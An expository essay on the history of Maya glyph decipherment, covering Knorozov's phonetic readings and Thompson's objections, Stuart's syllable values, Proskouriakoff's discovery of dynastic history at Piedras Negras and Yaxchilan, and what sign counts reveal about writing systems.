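Knorozov (1952), in *Древняя письменность Центральной Америки* ("The Ancient Writing of Central America"), argued that no people had ever used a script made up wholly or mainly of ideograms. Egyptian, Chinese, Sumerian and Hittite writing, which scholars could already read, had all included phonetic signs from the beginning, so he reasoned that Maya writing probably did too.

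Knorozov also rejected the idea in Morley's latest book that scripts progress from pictures to ideas and then to sounds. He replied that scripts like Egyptian and Chinese gained signs over time and so became less like alphabets.

Knorozov also argued, less convincingly, that Maya writing was not purely phonetic. He said that alphabets came from peoples who had no class of priests or officials guarding an older script, and Landa reports that Maya priests kept writing to themselves. This generalises from a few cases and proves little about the Maya. He had better evidence in the Maya books, which contain many recognisable pictures and spell the same word in different ways.

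Knorozov concluded that the Maya script had the same three kinds of sign as Egyptian: word signs, phonetic signs and determinatives. He called the word signs "ideograms", but he defined them as signs with both a meaning and a sound, which makes them logograms. A single sign could be used in all three ways. In Egyptian, for example, a picture of an eye can stand for the verb "do" and also serve as an unpronounced determinative in the word "sleep". Zender points out that Knorozov knew Champollion's work well and followed him in asking how a sign functions in a given text rather than what it originally depicted.

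Thompson tried to understand the dog glyph by finding out what the Maya believed about dogs, whereas Knorozov tried to find out how it was pronounced.

### Birds, a dog and a noose

Knorozov began with animals because the Maya books often have a picture below the text, and the zoologist G. M. Allen and the Mayanist Alfred Tozzer had already identified the animals in 1910. Their identifications therefore did not depend on his readings. He warned that captions and pictures do not always match. On one pair of pages in the Dresden Codex, the pictures show different actions while the captions hardly change.

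The readings below use the spelling of the colonial dictionaries, in which *c* stands for a plain *k* sound and *k* for a *k* sound made with a catch in the throat.

1. **Quetzal.** One caption in the Dresden Codex accompanies a woman with a quetzal on her head. Its first glyph is a single sign written twice, and the sign is Landa's *ku*. This gives *kuk*, the Yucatec for "quetzal".
2. **Vulture.** Another glyph has the same *ku* followed by a hand. Scholars already knew the glyph for "west", *chikin*, which has this hand over the sun, so Knorozov gave the hand the sound *ch*. The result is *kuch*, "vulture". The glyph appears in both the Dresden and Madrid books, each time with a picture of a king vulture.
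3. **Turkey.** A glyph above a turkey in the Madrid Codex begins with Landa's *cu*. The Yucatec for "turkey" is *cutz*, so the second sign, which is not in Landa's list, should be *tz*.
4. **Dog.** The glyph that regularly appears above dogs begins with this new *tz* sign and ends with Landa's *l*. Knorozov read it as *tzul*, "dog".

The fourth step is the most important. De Rosny had already read the turkey glyph in 1876, but he had not found its second sign in another word. Knorozov did, and when he gave the sign the same value it had in "turkey", the result was a word for the animal pictured with it.

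Scholars who read the glyphs as ideas took the first sign of the dog glyph for a dog's ribs, and therefore for a symbol of the dog. But the same sign occurs in other glyphs, and Knorozov complained that these scholars saw dogs there too, even when the pictures showed nothing like a dog. If the sign stands for a sound, it can appear in the words for "dog" and "turkey" without any connection between the two animals.

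The turkey caption contains another confirmation. The turkey glyph is next to a short form of the word *le*, "noose", which Landa had used as an example of Maya spelling. With the pronoun *u*, "his", the glyphs read *u le cutz*, "his noose for turkeys". The picture shows a turkey caught in a noose that hangs from a tree. Knorozov remarked that decipherers had overlooked this for a hundred years.

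He found a further check in the calendar. The glyph for the month Muan is normally the head of a *muan* owl, but on one page of the Dresden Codex a different glyph appears instead, which Thompson called the "spiral variant". Specialists from Förstemann to Thompson had agreed from the calculations around it that it meant Muan, so Knorozov could test his sound values against a name that he had not chosen. He thought that the scribe had spelled the name by sound, beginning with a sign for *mu*. He found the same sign in a list of animals, in a glyph that he read as *ulum*, another word for "turkey". He also found it in *u mut*, which follows the names of birds in captions and means something like "her omen".

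Knorozov listed 200 words in a second paper, *Письменность древних майя* ("The Writing of the Ancient Maya", 1955). One was *cuch*, "burden", which he checked against the colonial Motul dictionary of Yucatec. Thompson had already read this word with the help of Landa's *cu*, as Knorozov had pointed out in 1952.

The Yucatec words for "burden" (*cuch*) and "vulture" (*kuch*) sound almost alike to a Spanish ear, but they begin with different consonants. The scribes began "burden" with the sign that Landa lists as *cu*, and "vulture" with the one he lists as *ku*. A symbolist has no reason to expect the signs to follow such a small difference in pronunciation.

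Knorozov gave four reasons for thinking his decipherment correct:

- The spellings followed principles known from other mixed scripts.
- The sounds agreed with Landa's list, which came from Maya informants.
- The words were ordinary ones that the dictionaries recorded.
- The pictures confirmed their meanings.

The first is weak, because a decipherer who expects an Egyptian kind of script can easily find one. The other three are much stronger together than separately. Whorf had also used dictionaries and pictures, but he changed the values he gave signs to suit the word he wanted.

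Knorozov's method also left room to force a reading, as earlier decipherers had done. He assumed that scribes could write signs out of order and that a sign's vowel could vary. But he hardly needed this freedom to read the animal names, because the signs keep the same consonants from word to word.

### The silent vowel

If the signs stand for syllables, the glyph for *cutz*, "turkey", should read *cu-tzu* or *cu-tza*, with an extra vowel at the end. Knorozov did not at first explain these extra vowels. In 1952 he said that a sign could stand for a single consonant, especially at the end of a word. In 1955 he divided the phonetic signs into four classes, and put most of those in the animal names into a class whose signs stood for a syllable at the start of a word and a single consonant at the end.

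He later proposed a rule, now called synharmony, for the unspoken vowel. When a scribe wrote a consonant-vowel-consonant word with two syllabic signs, the silent vowel of the second sign repeated the vowel of the first. The word for "turkey", *cutz*, should then be written *cu-tzu*.

The rule makes the step from "turkey" to "dog" more convincing because it lets a reader predict the vowel of "dog" from the turkey glyph alone. By the rule, the unknown sign in the turkey glyph is *tzu*, although the sign's own vowel is silent in *cutz*. The same sign begins the dog glyph, where its vowel is pronounced, and the word is *tzul*.

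The rule has many exceptions, including one in Knorozov's first group of readings. Scholars now read the hand sign as *chi*, which makes the spelling of "vulture" *ku-chi*, with an *i* where the rule requires a *u*. *The Syllabic Sign we and an Apologia for Delayed Decipherment* discusses another case, the name that a king of Yaxchilan had before he took the throne. Inscriptions at Yaxchilan spell the first part *che-le-we*, which follows the rule, but a panel from a smaller place nearby has *che-le-wa*. Scribes likewise wrote a word in the name of a king of Naranjo, in Guatemala, as both *ti-li-wi* and *ti-li-wa*.

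Many specialists now think that scribes sometimes chose a mismatched vowel to show that the vowel before it was long or otherwise unusual. One proposal is that people at Yaxchilan had started to shorten the long *e* in the king's name, while the sculptor of the panel still spelled the older pronunciation. Testing this would take more examples. Knorozov's rule remains a good guide to what a scribe would normally do, but it is not reliable enough to settle a doubtful reading.

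### What Knorozov got wrong

The 1955 paper gave values for 150 signs and translated whole phrases, but much of it is no longer accepted. Knorozov marked about two dozen signs and twenty of the words as examples of uncertain readings. In a May 1956 letter to Frans Blom, who had also thought that the glyphs recorded sounds, he wrote that some of his own interpretations had turned out to be wrong.

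Some of his mistakes came from following Egyptian too closely. He thought Maya writing had determinatives, which it probably lacks, and he took Landa's *cu* sign to be an unpronounced sign for "season" or "period" in the glyphs for months and the katun. Knorozov also proposed classes of phonetic signs for syllables that end in a consonant, such as *ak* and *bal*, but the syllabic signs scholars now recognise all stand for syllables that end in a vowel.

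Knorozov often read a sign's sound correctly but misidentified what the sign depicted. He explained *ka* as stalks of cut grass, from a verb meaning "cut", although the sign shows a fish's fin and takes its sound from the word for "fish".

Knorozov's reading of the hand sign shows how a wrong vowel could spread to other words. He found the hand in the glyphs for both "west" and "deer". The Yucatec word for "deer" was *ceh*, and he supposed that an older form was *che*, so he gave the hand the value *che*. This did not fit *chikin*, "west", and although *chikin* was better known than the supposed *che*, he suggested that the Maya might once have said *chekin*. The word for "deer" in the Classic inscriptions was *chij*, so the hand is *chi* and *chikin* needs no correction.

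But he was right to suspect that the dictionaries did not give the original forms. In 1955 he changed his reading of "sky" from the Yucatec *caan* to an older *chaan*, which is close to the Classic *chan*. In a 1959 article, he proposed that the Classic inscriptions might be in Ch'ol (Sheseña 2020, *Correspondence between Frans Blom and Yuriy Knorozov*). Specialists now place the language of the inscriptions in the same branch of the Mayan family as Ch'ol.

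### A Soviet discovery

Knorozov's results became public as a Soviet achievement before specialists could examine them. According to Beliaev's *«Красный филолог разгадал загадку центральноамериканской иероглифики»* ("A Red Philologist Has Solved the Riddle of Central American Hieroglyphics"), the Moscow newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* announced the decipherment in the summer of 1952, before Knorozov's paper appeared.

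The journal *Sovetskaya Etnografiya* published the paper with a preface in which the editors wrote that "only a Soviet scholar, armed with Marxist-Leninist methodology" could have made such progress on a problem that had defeated bourgeois scholars. Knorozov also attacked Western scholarship. He accused American scholars of turning Maya culture into theological and astrological nonsense, and of praising the ancient Maya while treating their living descendants as degenerate.

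He had a point about the calendar, which had taken up most specialists' time for decades. But the rhetoric gave readers an easy reason to dismiss the paper, even though the evidence from the turkey and the dog that a sign stood for *tz* did not depend on Knorozov's politics.

The paper reached Mexico quickly. In May 1953 the Soviet embassy there published a Spanish translation in its bulletin. *Библиография трудов Ю.В. Кнорозова*, a list of Knorozov's works, records a second Mexican edition in 1954. Blom, who was living in southern Mexico, had heard of the paper in April 1953 from the historian Charles Upson Clark. Blom wrote to the embassy, received several copies and sent some to colleagues in the United States.

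On 12 September 1955 Blom wrote to Knorozov asking for his new publications, and offered in return a map of the Lacandon forest, in the Mexican state of Chiapas, that he had spent more than twenty years compiling. The same day he told Clark that several American colleagues were afraid to write to Knorozov in case the authorities investigated them. Knorozov sent his Russian translation of Landa, and later his articles. In his letter of May 1956 he asked for criticism and for more sources on Mayan languages, saying that he had only the Motul dictionary.

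Blom forwarded some of this material to Thompson, who complained that Knorozov had called the work of Western scholars useless. Sheseña thinks the accusation was wrong, but it was close to what Knorozov had written in 1955. He had claimed that recent American work had hopelessly confused the question, and that its few acceptable interpretations were lucky guesses in a mass of absurd ones.

Blom never endorsed the decipherment in print. One biographer concluded that he had rejected it, but the letters show no disagreement, and Sheseña argues that Blom circulated the papers because he thought Knorozov was right. That is plausible, given Blom's earlier views. He was old and in poor health by then and died in 1963.

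### Thompson's objections

Thompson reviewed Knorozov's work in the Mexican journal *Yan* in 1953 and emphasized its Marxist claims. In 1959 he published a long article on the subject in *American Antiquity*, the main American journal of archaeology. Two of its arguments deserve an answer.

Thompson objected that *tzul* was a rare word for "dog" and that the glyph should be read *pek*, the ordinary Yucatec word. His objection had some merit. Knorozov had claimed in 1952 that all his words were common ones in the dictionaries, but his 1955 list cites a dictionary for "turkey", "burden" and "vulture" and not for "dog".

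Zender, Beliaev and Davletshin reply with an English example. *Hound* is now less common than *dog*, but *hund* was the normal word in Old English, and nobody would expect to find *dog* instead in an Anglo-Saxon manuscript. How often people use a word today is weak evidence of how often scribes used it centuries ago.

The spelling is more direct evidence against *pek*. The dog glyph has two signs, Landa's *l* and the *tz* of "turkey", and *pek* contains neither sound. It would be a reasonable guess if the glyph were a single picture, which would leave the pronunciation open. To keep *pek*, Thompson had to treat both signs as silent or symbolic in this glyph.

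He also argued that if Knorozov's readings were correct, "the rate of decipherment should have accelerated astonishingly", because in a code each solved sign makes the others easier to solve. He repeated this argument in his 1962 catalogue of signs and in the 1971 edition of *Maya Hieroglyphic Writing*.

This is a fair test. Brinton had used it against Cyrus Thomas's "key" in the 1890s, and Champollion had passed it within months. Knorozov had invited it by declaring in 1952 that the decipherment was finished and that only the study of Maya literature remained. In a later English article, *The Problem of Deciphering Mayan Writing*, he compared decipherment to finding a key that a reader could then apply to the next text without starting again. By that standard his key worked badly, since his longer translations were often wrong.

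But slow progress can have other causes. Zender and his co-authors point out that Maya writing is not a code. It has hundreds of signs, which changed shape over almost two thousand years and grew to resemble one another, and even in 2016 there were gaps in the list of known syllables. Because several signs could stand for the same syllable, finding the correct value of one left the others unread, and very few people were working on them in 1959. Thompson had observed that the readings were not multiplying, but this did not show that the existing ones were false, and he had no good alternative explanation for the turkey and the dog.

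### From Copenhagen to Palenque

Knorozov had some support from early on. The Swedish linguist Tor Ulving published a favourable review in 1955. In August 1956 Knorozov presented his work to foreign specialists at the International Congress of Americanists in Copenhagen. He could not travel abroad again for more than thirty years.

*The Problem of the Study of the Maya Hieroglyphic Writing* (Knorozov 1958) brought the argument to readers of *American Antiquity* more than five years after the Russian original. The article cites de Rosny's 1876 essay, which contains the turkey reading. It opens by claiming that the Quechua and Aymara of the Andes certainly had hieroglyphic writing of the same type as that of Egypt and China, which must have put off some readers. Scholars have not accepted this claim, but the argument about Maya writing did not depend on it.

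The American archaeologists David Kelley and Michael Coe were among the few specialists who sided with Knorozov. Kelley published a defence of phonetic reading in 1962. On a building at Chichen Itza, in Yucatán, he read the name Kakupacal, written partly in syllabic signs. Colonial accounts give this as the name of a Maya captain. The reading was valuable evidence because Knorozov's main examples had been words for animals in the Maya books, and Kelley's was the name of a historical person.

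Coe's wife, Sophie Coe, translated the 1958 article. She also translated much of Knorozov's 1963 book for *Selected chapters from the writing of the Maya Indians*, which Harvard's Peabody Museum published in 1967. Tatiana Proskouriakoff, a Russian-born American scholar, edited the volume. She had already shown by other means that the monuments recorded the lives of kings.

In July 1970, *Nuevas tendencias en el descifre de la escritura maya*, a survey of the field in Revista de la Universidad, still described Thompson and Knorozov as the two people who had opened the way for later research. It reported Thompson's view that Maya writing was not a more or less faithful transcription of speech. Eighteen years after Knorozov's first paper, the survey still did not treat the question of whether the script recorded speech as settled.

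Opinion changed quickly after a meeting at Palenque in December 1973. There, the artist Linda Schele, the student Peter Mathews and the Yale linguist Floyd Lounsbury combined dates, repeated titles and phonetic readings to reconstruct most of a list of the city's kings.

Scribes could write the name of the king *Pakal*, "shield", with a picture of a shield or with the three signs *pa-ka-la*. Because both spellings named the same king, scholars did not have to guess from a picture what *pa-ka-la* meant. The silent *a* at the end followed Knorozov's rule. This reading came in 1973, 21 years after Knorozov's 1952 paper. Thompson died in 1975 without having accepted the phonetic system.

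### Ten more syllables

By the 1980s most scholars of Maya writing used phonetic readings, but they still disagreed about many signs. In *Ten Phonetic Syllables* (1987), David Stuart proposed or strengthened values for ten of them: *ts'i*, *pi*, *wi*, *tsi*, *yi*, *xa*, *xi*, *yo*, *lo* and *hi*. He used Knorozov's method but had far more material, including hundreds of painted pots and new drawings of inscriptions.

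He began *ts'i* with an unusual spelling of the month Zotz', whose name means "bat". The linguist John Justeson had suggested that its second sign began with *ts'*, but could not tell which vowel followed. Stuart noticed what looked like the same sign before *bi* or *ba* in many other texts, where *ts'i* would give *ts'ib*, "write" or "paint". He then looked for places where the meaning was clear from the picture:

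- On one pot, a man writes in an open book. The glyphs in front of him read *a-ts'i-bi*, for *ah ts'ib*, "scribe".
- In the Madrid Codex, two gods hold brushes and ink pots, and the caption includes *u-ts'i-bi*, "he writes" or "his writing".
- On other pots, *u ts'ib* comes before a personal name, and seems to mean "the painting of" that person. Two pots with the same name in this position have scenes in the same style, as they should if one artist painted both.

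The third case is a particularly good test of Stuart's value for the sign, because the painter's style is evidence that does not depend on anyone's reading of the glyphs.

Scribes also varied the spelling between *ts'i-bi* and *ts'i-ba*, which gave Stuart another exception to the vowel rule. Stuart and the German epigrapher Nikolai Grube independently found that a bat's head could replace the *ts'i* sign in a formula that pot painters repeated around the rims of vessels. The bat's head was therefore another sign for the same syllable, and epigraphers could now read *ts'i* wherever the bat's head appeared.

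To support the reading *pi*, Stuart used dates from Chichen Itza that include a word for counting years. Reading the sign as *pi* makes this word *pis*, which appears in the same kind of phrase, "in the seventh tun", in the Book of Chilam Balam of Chumayel. At Copan, one sign for *pi* replaces another in the glyph that names the city's ruling house. Stuart added that the second sign might have a different vowel, perhaps *pu*, because he had found the two exchanged only at the ends of words, where the vowel is silent.

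He also left undecided whether one glyph meant "fire" or "smoke". Later, in a note archived with *The syllable sign tza*, he wrote that his reading of *yo*, though widely accepted, did not work in every context.

The *ts'i* sign also appears on a small stone sculpture of a crouching dog from Tonina, a Maya city in Chiapas. The inscription on its back begins *u-ts'i-i*. The word for "dog" is *ts'i'* in many Mayan languages, including those in the same branch as the language of the inscriptions. The text therefore opens with "the dog of", probably followed by the owner's name, and uses neither Knorozov's *tzul* nor Thompson's *pek* for "dog".

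## Proskouriakoff and the history in Maya inscriptions

In 1960 Tatiana Proskouriakoff showed that Maya monuments recorded the lives of rulers. She did this by studying dates and pictures, without relying on the sound of any glyph. For some decades before that, the leading authorities had held that the monuments were about time, astronomy and religion, and contained no human events. Because of her work, specialists already knew that the monuments recorded rulers' lives when they worked out the names of Palenque's kings in 1973.

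### Morley's unread glyphs

Brinton had predicted in the 1890s that Maya inscriptions would mostly describe the movements of the heavenly bodies, but Sylvanus Morley at first expected them to record history. In *An Introduction to the Study of the Maya Hieroglyphs* (1915), he called them "fundamentally" historical. He separated the glyphs for counting time, which scholars largely understood, from a "textual residue" that probably recorded what had happened on those dates.

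F. W. Hodge, who headed the government bureau that published the book, estimated in his covering letter that scholars knew "possibly two-fifths of all the glyphs". He compared them to someone who could read only the dates in a history of the United States. Such a reader would find 4 July 1776 and 12 April 1861, each followed by unknown characters, and would reasonably suppose that the characters described events.

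Morley gave four reasons for his view. Cities such as Quirigua, in Guatemala, put up monuments exactly 1,800 days apart, an interval that matches no astronomical cycle. Carving styles change in the same order as the dates, so most of the dates must be from the carvers' own time. The number of monuments grows slowly, peaks and then drops abruptly, as it might if a people had prospered and declined. Spanish writers also agreed that the Maya of Yucatán had kept histories in their books.

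These are good reasons to think the monuments were public works of known date, but much weaker reasons to think the texts named anyone. Morley sometimes used "historical" to mean only that a monument was as old as the date inscribed on it.

He came closer to the truth in his worked examples. At Piedras Negras, a ruined city in Guatemala, he found four dates on Stela 1, an upright carved slab. They covered about 32 years, and he remarked that this would fit a single lifetime or one person's time in an important office. At Quirigua he found the same two dates on four monuments, and picked out a glyph beside each date that might name the event. He guessed that the first date was the city's founding. Specialists now know that it was a king's accession, and that on the second, in AD 738, this king had the ruler of Copan beheaded.

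Morley did not pursue these clues. He thought that all the real progress had come through the calendar, taught beginners to start there, and predicted that more and more of the unread glyphs would turn out to concern time. By 1946, when he published his general book *The Ancient Maya*, he had reversed his position and thought the monuments probably never named individual people.

### The other 110 dates

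Thompson agreed with Morley's later view. In *Maya Hieroglyphic Writing*, he called it "well-nigh inconceivable" that the dates on stelae referred to historical events or the deeds of individuals. He argued that the Maya regarded the endless progress of time as the supreme mystery of their religion, and that human affairs were insignificant beside it. He thought adding wars and marriages to such a record would be like a tourist carving his initials on Donatello's *David*.

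He had some evidence for this. Many inscriptions open with an Initial Series, a full date counted in days from a fixed starting point. Thompson put the number of legible carved examples at about 340, of which about 230 marked the end of a round unit of the count, such as a katun or a quarter of one. So most monuments did celebrate the passage of time.

That leaves about 110 Initial Series, nearly a third, that fall on apparently ordinary days. Thompson thought scribes had chosen almost all of these dates for their connection with the monument's dedication or the end of the current katun. He thought the dates usually gave the correct position in the solar year or a position of the moon. He admitted that the evidence did not yet cover every case, but expected future research to supply the rest.

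The solar explanation relied on the 365-day Maya year drifting against the seasons by about a day every four years. Scholars looked for inscriptions in which priests had recorded the drift. Stela K at Quirigua, for example, has a date 210 days before its dedication. The American scholar Charles Bowditch calculated that the calendar had by then run 210 days ahead of the seasons, and Morley accepted this as the explanation. But the inscriptions contain so many intervals that a few will match an astronomical quantity by chance. Thompson himself warned of such "pitfalls of coincidence" when criticising Spinden's correlation of the calendars.

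Thompson explained a few of the 110 differently. He thought some repeated a date from an earlier monument, or marked its anniversary, because the date was important "for sundry reasons". He cited Lintel 3 at Piedras Negras but did not say why its date was important. Proskouriakoff later identified that date as the twenty-year anniversary of a king's accession.

He also noticed that some texts, especially at Yaxchilan, seemed to have no period ending. He was not sure that these were real exceptions, because the scribes might have expressed the period ending in a way that scholars did not yet understand, or carved it on an altar or lintel that had since disappeared. Explanations like these meant that almost no inscription could have counted against his theory.

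### The groups of stelae at Piedras Negras

According to an obituary, *Tatiana Proskouriakoff*, the Carnegie Institution planned to retire its whole Maya staff when it wound up the programme, but the archaeologist Alfred Kidder persuaded it to keep the three youngest on reduced salaries. Proskouriakoff was one of them. She no longer had any assigned duties, so she turned to the glyphs full time.

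Proskouriakoff later described her discovery in an article for the Penn Museum. It began in 1943, when Thompson corrected the date of Stela 14 at Piedras Negras from AD 800 to 761 and remarked in passing that this made it the first monument in front of its temple. Several years later, she realised that every stela with the same kind of scene was the first at its location.

Archaeology's *Translating Maya History* describes the "niche" stelae, which show a person in elaborate costume sitting on a cushion inside a niche, with astronomical signs and a grotesque bird above and footprints going up a ladder below. After each one, the city put up stelae with different subjects in the same place, about every five years, until it started a new group near another temple. Proskouriakoff sorted more than forty stelae into seven such groups.

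She first thought that the niche scene showed the dedication of a temple, and that the ladder represented the ascent to the sky of a sacrificial victim, whose body sometimes lies at its foot. She therefore looked for a glyph found only on these stelae, hoping that it would be the glyph for human sacrifice. What she found did not fit:

- Each niche stela has a date shortly before its dedication, followed by what Thompson had jokingly called the "toothache glyph", which resembles a head with a bandage tied round the jaw.
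- Later stelae often record anniversaries of that date, but only in the same group.
- The earliest date in each group is between 12 and 31 years before the toothache date, and comes with a glyph known as the "upended frog". No monument recorded this event when it happened. The city began to commemorate it only after the toothache event.
- Neighbouring groups overlap in time, but the only dates they share are a few period endings.

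An event that went unnoticed at the time but became important a couple of decades later is most easily explained as the birth of someone who went on to gain power. On this view, the toothache glyph marks that person's accession, and the figure seated high in the niche is the new ruler. If this was right, the city should have stopped celebrating each ruler's pair of dates when that ruler died.

Proskouriakoff therefore measured the time each group covered. She knew the full spans of only three groups: 60, 64 and 56 years. Three is a small sample, but the spans could easily have failed to fit a human lifetime. Records of a god's cult or a temple could have continued for centuries, and records tied to a calendar cycle should all have covered the same length of time.

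Her next test was more demanding. If the two dates belonged to one person, the same name should follow both, and each group should have a different name. Within each group, the glyphs after the two dates did match. The name had three or four glyphs, and the scribes sometimes omitted or replaced one, as they might with a ruler's lesser titles, but the first glyph was always the same.

In *Historical Implications of a Pattern of Dates at Piedras Negras, Guatemala*, Proskouriakoff (1960) also tested the rival explanation that scribes chose the dates for their positions in the solar year or the lunar month. If they had, the glyphs that followed should have had some connection with those positions, but she found none. She described the first event only as something in the nature of a birth or "name day", since a naming ceremony soon after birth would have produced the same pattern.

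### A royal family in order

Her best evidence that the names belonged to the people in the carvings came from Stelae 1, 2 and 3. The back of each shows a figure in a long robe, which many specialists had taken for a male priest. The texts give the same birth date and the same two name glyphs, with a woman's face as a prefix, recognisable by a lock of hair or a dark spot on the forehead. Stela 3 also shows a small figure sitting beside the robed one, and its text gives a second birth date, followed by a different name that also has women's faces in front of it.

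The table combines the dates on Stelae 1 and 3 with the birth and accession of the king whose group includes them. Later scholars identified the marriage.

| Maya date | Year AD | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9.11.12.7.2 | 664 | birth of the king |
| 9.12.2.0.16 | 674 | birth of the woman |
| 9.12.14.10.16 | 686 | their marriage |
| 9.12.14.13.1 | 687 | the king's accession |
| 9.13.14.13.1 | 706 | twenty *tuns* since the accession (last date on Stela 1) |
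| 9.13.16.4.6 | 708 | birth of their daughter |
| 9.13.19.13.1 | 711 | twenty-five *tuns* since the accession |
| 9.14.0.0.0 | 711 | end of a katun (last date on Stela 3) |

The woman was 12 when she married, 33 when her daughter was born and 37 at the end of the katun. The robed figure on the back of Stela 1 has no child beside her, and the daughter was born about a year and a half after the last date on that monument. The daughter appears as a child on Stela 3 and was three years old by its last date. Proskouriakoff asked how anyone could reasonably doubt that the carvings showed one woman and her little daughter. A family group was also hard to explain as a religious subject.

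Morley and Thompson had both worked through these dates. Morley recommended the text of Stela 3 to beginners in 1915 because each number leads so regularly to the next date. He noted that it opened with the same date as Stela 1, which stood in front of the same building. Thompson used the text in 1950 as a clear example of how scribes linked dates, and he found no errors in the Maya calculations. Both men could check the arithmetic without knowing what had happened on those days.

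The last date on Stela 3 is a period ending, the kind of date Thompson thought the monuments existed to celebrate. He was right that the Maya timed their monuments by the calendar, but the family used the occasion to record its own history.

### Emblem glyphs and Yaxchilan

Two years before Proskouriakoff's paper, the German-born scholar Heinrich Berlin had found evidence that the inscriptions also contained local information. Houston (1986), in *Problematic Emblem Glyphs*, describes the group of signs that Berlin identified, which has a main sign that varies with the site or dynasty and other signs that stay much the same. Berlin called the group an "emblem glyph". He avoided names such as "lineage glyph" because he could not tell whether the main sign stood for a place or a ruling family.

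Emblem glyphs fitted poorly with the theory that the monuments were a count of time, because they differed from city to city, while time was the same everywhere. They did not refute the theory, because the variable sign might have named a local god. Barrois and García (2011), in *El Glifo-Emblema, un glifo dinástico maya*, give the modern reading, "divine lord of" the place or kingdom, so an emblem glyph is a royal title. Berlin correctly recognised a group of signs tied to particular cities about fifteen years before scholars settled how to read the word for "lord". Riese, in *A la memoria de Heinrich Berlin*, calls him the founder of the historical method of decipherment.

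Proskouriakoff then turned to Yaxchilan, upriver from Piedras Negras on the opposite bank. Her 1960 paper had already noted that certain glyphs at Yaxchilan, placed just after dates, appeared with particular kinds of scene. She interpreted these glyphs as verbs and the ones that followed them as names. Her two long articles in the Mexican journal *Estudios de Cultura Maya*, in 1963 and 1964, set out the city's history. Izquierdo and Schele (2025), in *Alberto Ruz Lhuillier*, describe the articles as refuting what Thompson and many other colleagues believed.

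Lintels 29 and 30 at Yaxchilan record the birth and accession of a ruler Proskouriakoff called Bird-Jaguar, after the pictures in his name glyph. His accession, in 752, appears again on Stela 11, where he stands in a mask of the sun god before three prisoners. A man and a woman sit above him, with their names beside them. The man's name contains a jaguar and a shield, and the same name appears on earlier lintels, so she concluded that this man, Shield-Jaguar, was the previous king and perhaps Bird-Jaguar's father.

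Some of the Yaxchilan texts that had puzzled Thompson also made sense as history. They give a number of katuns with a prefix that he could not explain, and he had wondered whether the expression might be a disguised period ending. Proskouriakoff observed that it came with rulers' names, and suggested that it gave a ruler's age by counting the katuns from his birth.

Proskouriakoff could not fully explain Stela 12, which gives Bird-Jaguar's accession date with an unusual form of the glyph and a complicated name that includes a bat and a jaguar. She thought the name might belong to an heir, a co-ruler or a high official, but did not choose among them. Jaguar glyphs also appeared at Tikal and other distant cities, and she wondered whether they pointed to conquest, an alliance or a widespread lineage. She added that such speculation was as likely as not to lead her astray.

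### History without sounds

Proskouriakoff's argument did not depend on whether the upended frog was an ideogram. She knew from its position and its dates that it meant something like "was born", but her evidence did not show whether it stood for an idea, a word or a string of syllables. Specialists now read it as the verb *siyaj*, "was born". Similarly, she could follow Bird-Jaguar from one monument to another without knowing that the Maya word for "jaguar" was *balam*.

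Proskouriakoff's results bore indirectly on how the script worked. Thompson had thought that the reader supplied much of the order of a sentence. She found a regular sequence of date, action and name, which fits Mayan languages, where the verb normally comes before its subject. But a scribe using ideograms could have followed the same order, so this was only modest support for Knorozov.

Thompson reportedly told Proskouriakoff at first that she could not be right, then read the paper overnight and conceded the next day. Accepting that the monuments recorded history did not require him to accept Knorozov's syllabic readings, which he rejected. He was also well placed to judge her evidence, since it consisted largely of dates, some of which he had established himself.

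Alberto Ruz, the Mexican archaeologist who discovered Pakal's tomb at Palenque and edited the journal that published the Yaxchilan papers, objected to the age at death that the method later produced for the king. Schele and Mathews used the birth and death glyphs on the sarcophagus to argue that Pakal had died at about 80, but the physical anthropologists who had examined the skeleton for Ruz thought he had died some forty years younger. This was a serious objection because the skeletal evidence did not depend on the glyphs. Later work on the bones favoured the greater age.

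Proskouriakoff's method spread quickly to other cities. *Lords of Palenque*, a 1973 study of that city's kings, began its search for names with a pair of signs she had found in the name of a Piedras Negras ruler. Chinchilla and Houston credit her 1960 paper with establishing the general outline of the Piedras Negras dynasty's later history.

Proskouriakoff was more cautious about her findings than her successors were. In the Penn Museum article she wrote that the "dynastic hypothesis" was far from established to everyone's satisfaction. She also suggested that the Maya might have recorded births and accessions partly to predict how a reign would turn out, since they still mixed history with prophecy in colonial times. That would explain why so much astronomy accompanied the dates, and it was compatible with some of what Thompson had believed.

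She was equally cautious about phonetic decipherment. She cited Knorozov in 1960 and later edited the English translation of his book, but she doubted that "a completely linguistic rendering" of the texts was possible. Even if it was, scholars might not understand the texts, since they could read aloud colonial Maya books in the Latin alphabet but could not understand the many metaphors in them. When some colleagues predicted that computers would soon solve the script, she replied that the outcome would depend on what the programmers assumed about Maya writing. The results of a computer experiment in Russia had not been published. She hoped scholars would continue the slower work of studying texts and sculptures together, which she considered the only way to be sure that a reading matched what the scribe had meant.

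## What the number of signs says about a script

Counting the different signs in a script takes fewer assumptions than the computer analysis that Proskouriakoff was wary of. A scholar can do it without knowing the language or guessing what the pictures mean, and the total alone rules out some theories.

The number of different signs in a script depends on what the signs stand for. Most languages have about 20 to 40 distinct sounds, so an alphabet needs a few dozen letters. A syllabary needs more, but how many depends on the language. A language with 20 consonants and five vowels has 100 possible syllables made of a consonant plus a vowel, and 2,000 more if a syllable can also end in any of the consonants. *Signaries and Statistics* (2010), a blog post on the sizes of scripts, contrasts Fijian, in which every syllable ends in a vowel, with English, which allows syllables as complicated as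 "strength". Scripts that mix word signs with sound signs usually have several hundred signs, and a script with a separate sign for every word would need many thousands.

| Script | What the signs stand for | Different signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | consonants | 22 |
| Russian | consonants and vowels | 33 |
| Japanese hiragana | syllables | 46 |
| Cherokee | syllables | 85 |
| Linear B | syllables, plus signs for goods | about 90, plus over 100 for goods |
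| Modern Yi (south-west China) | syllables | 819 |
| Hittite hieroglyphs | words and syllables | about 500 |
| Sumerian cuneiform | words and syllables | about 600 |
| Maya | words and syllables | about 800 in all |
| Egyptian | words, consonants, kinds of thing | about 600 common ones, 1,500 or more in all |
| Chinese | mostly one-syllable words and word parts | about 3,500 in everyday use |

No known script has a separate sign for every word. Even in Chinese, most modern words take two or more characters. The ranges of sign counts for different types of script also overlap. Someone who found a long text in an unfamiliar script and didn't know it was Yi would probably take it for a mixed script. Mandarin has more than 1,200 syllables, according to the Chinese committee that the blog post cites, so a syllabary for Mandarin would have twice as many signs as Egyptian scribes commonly used.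 An inventory of 25 signs is strong evidence of an alphabet, but one of several hundred is harder to interpret, and the Egyptian and Maya inventories are at least that large.

### Counting Egyptian signs

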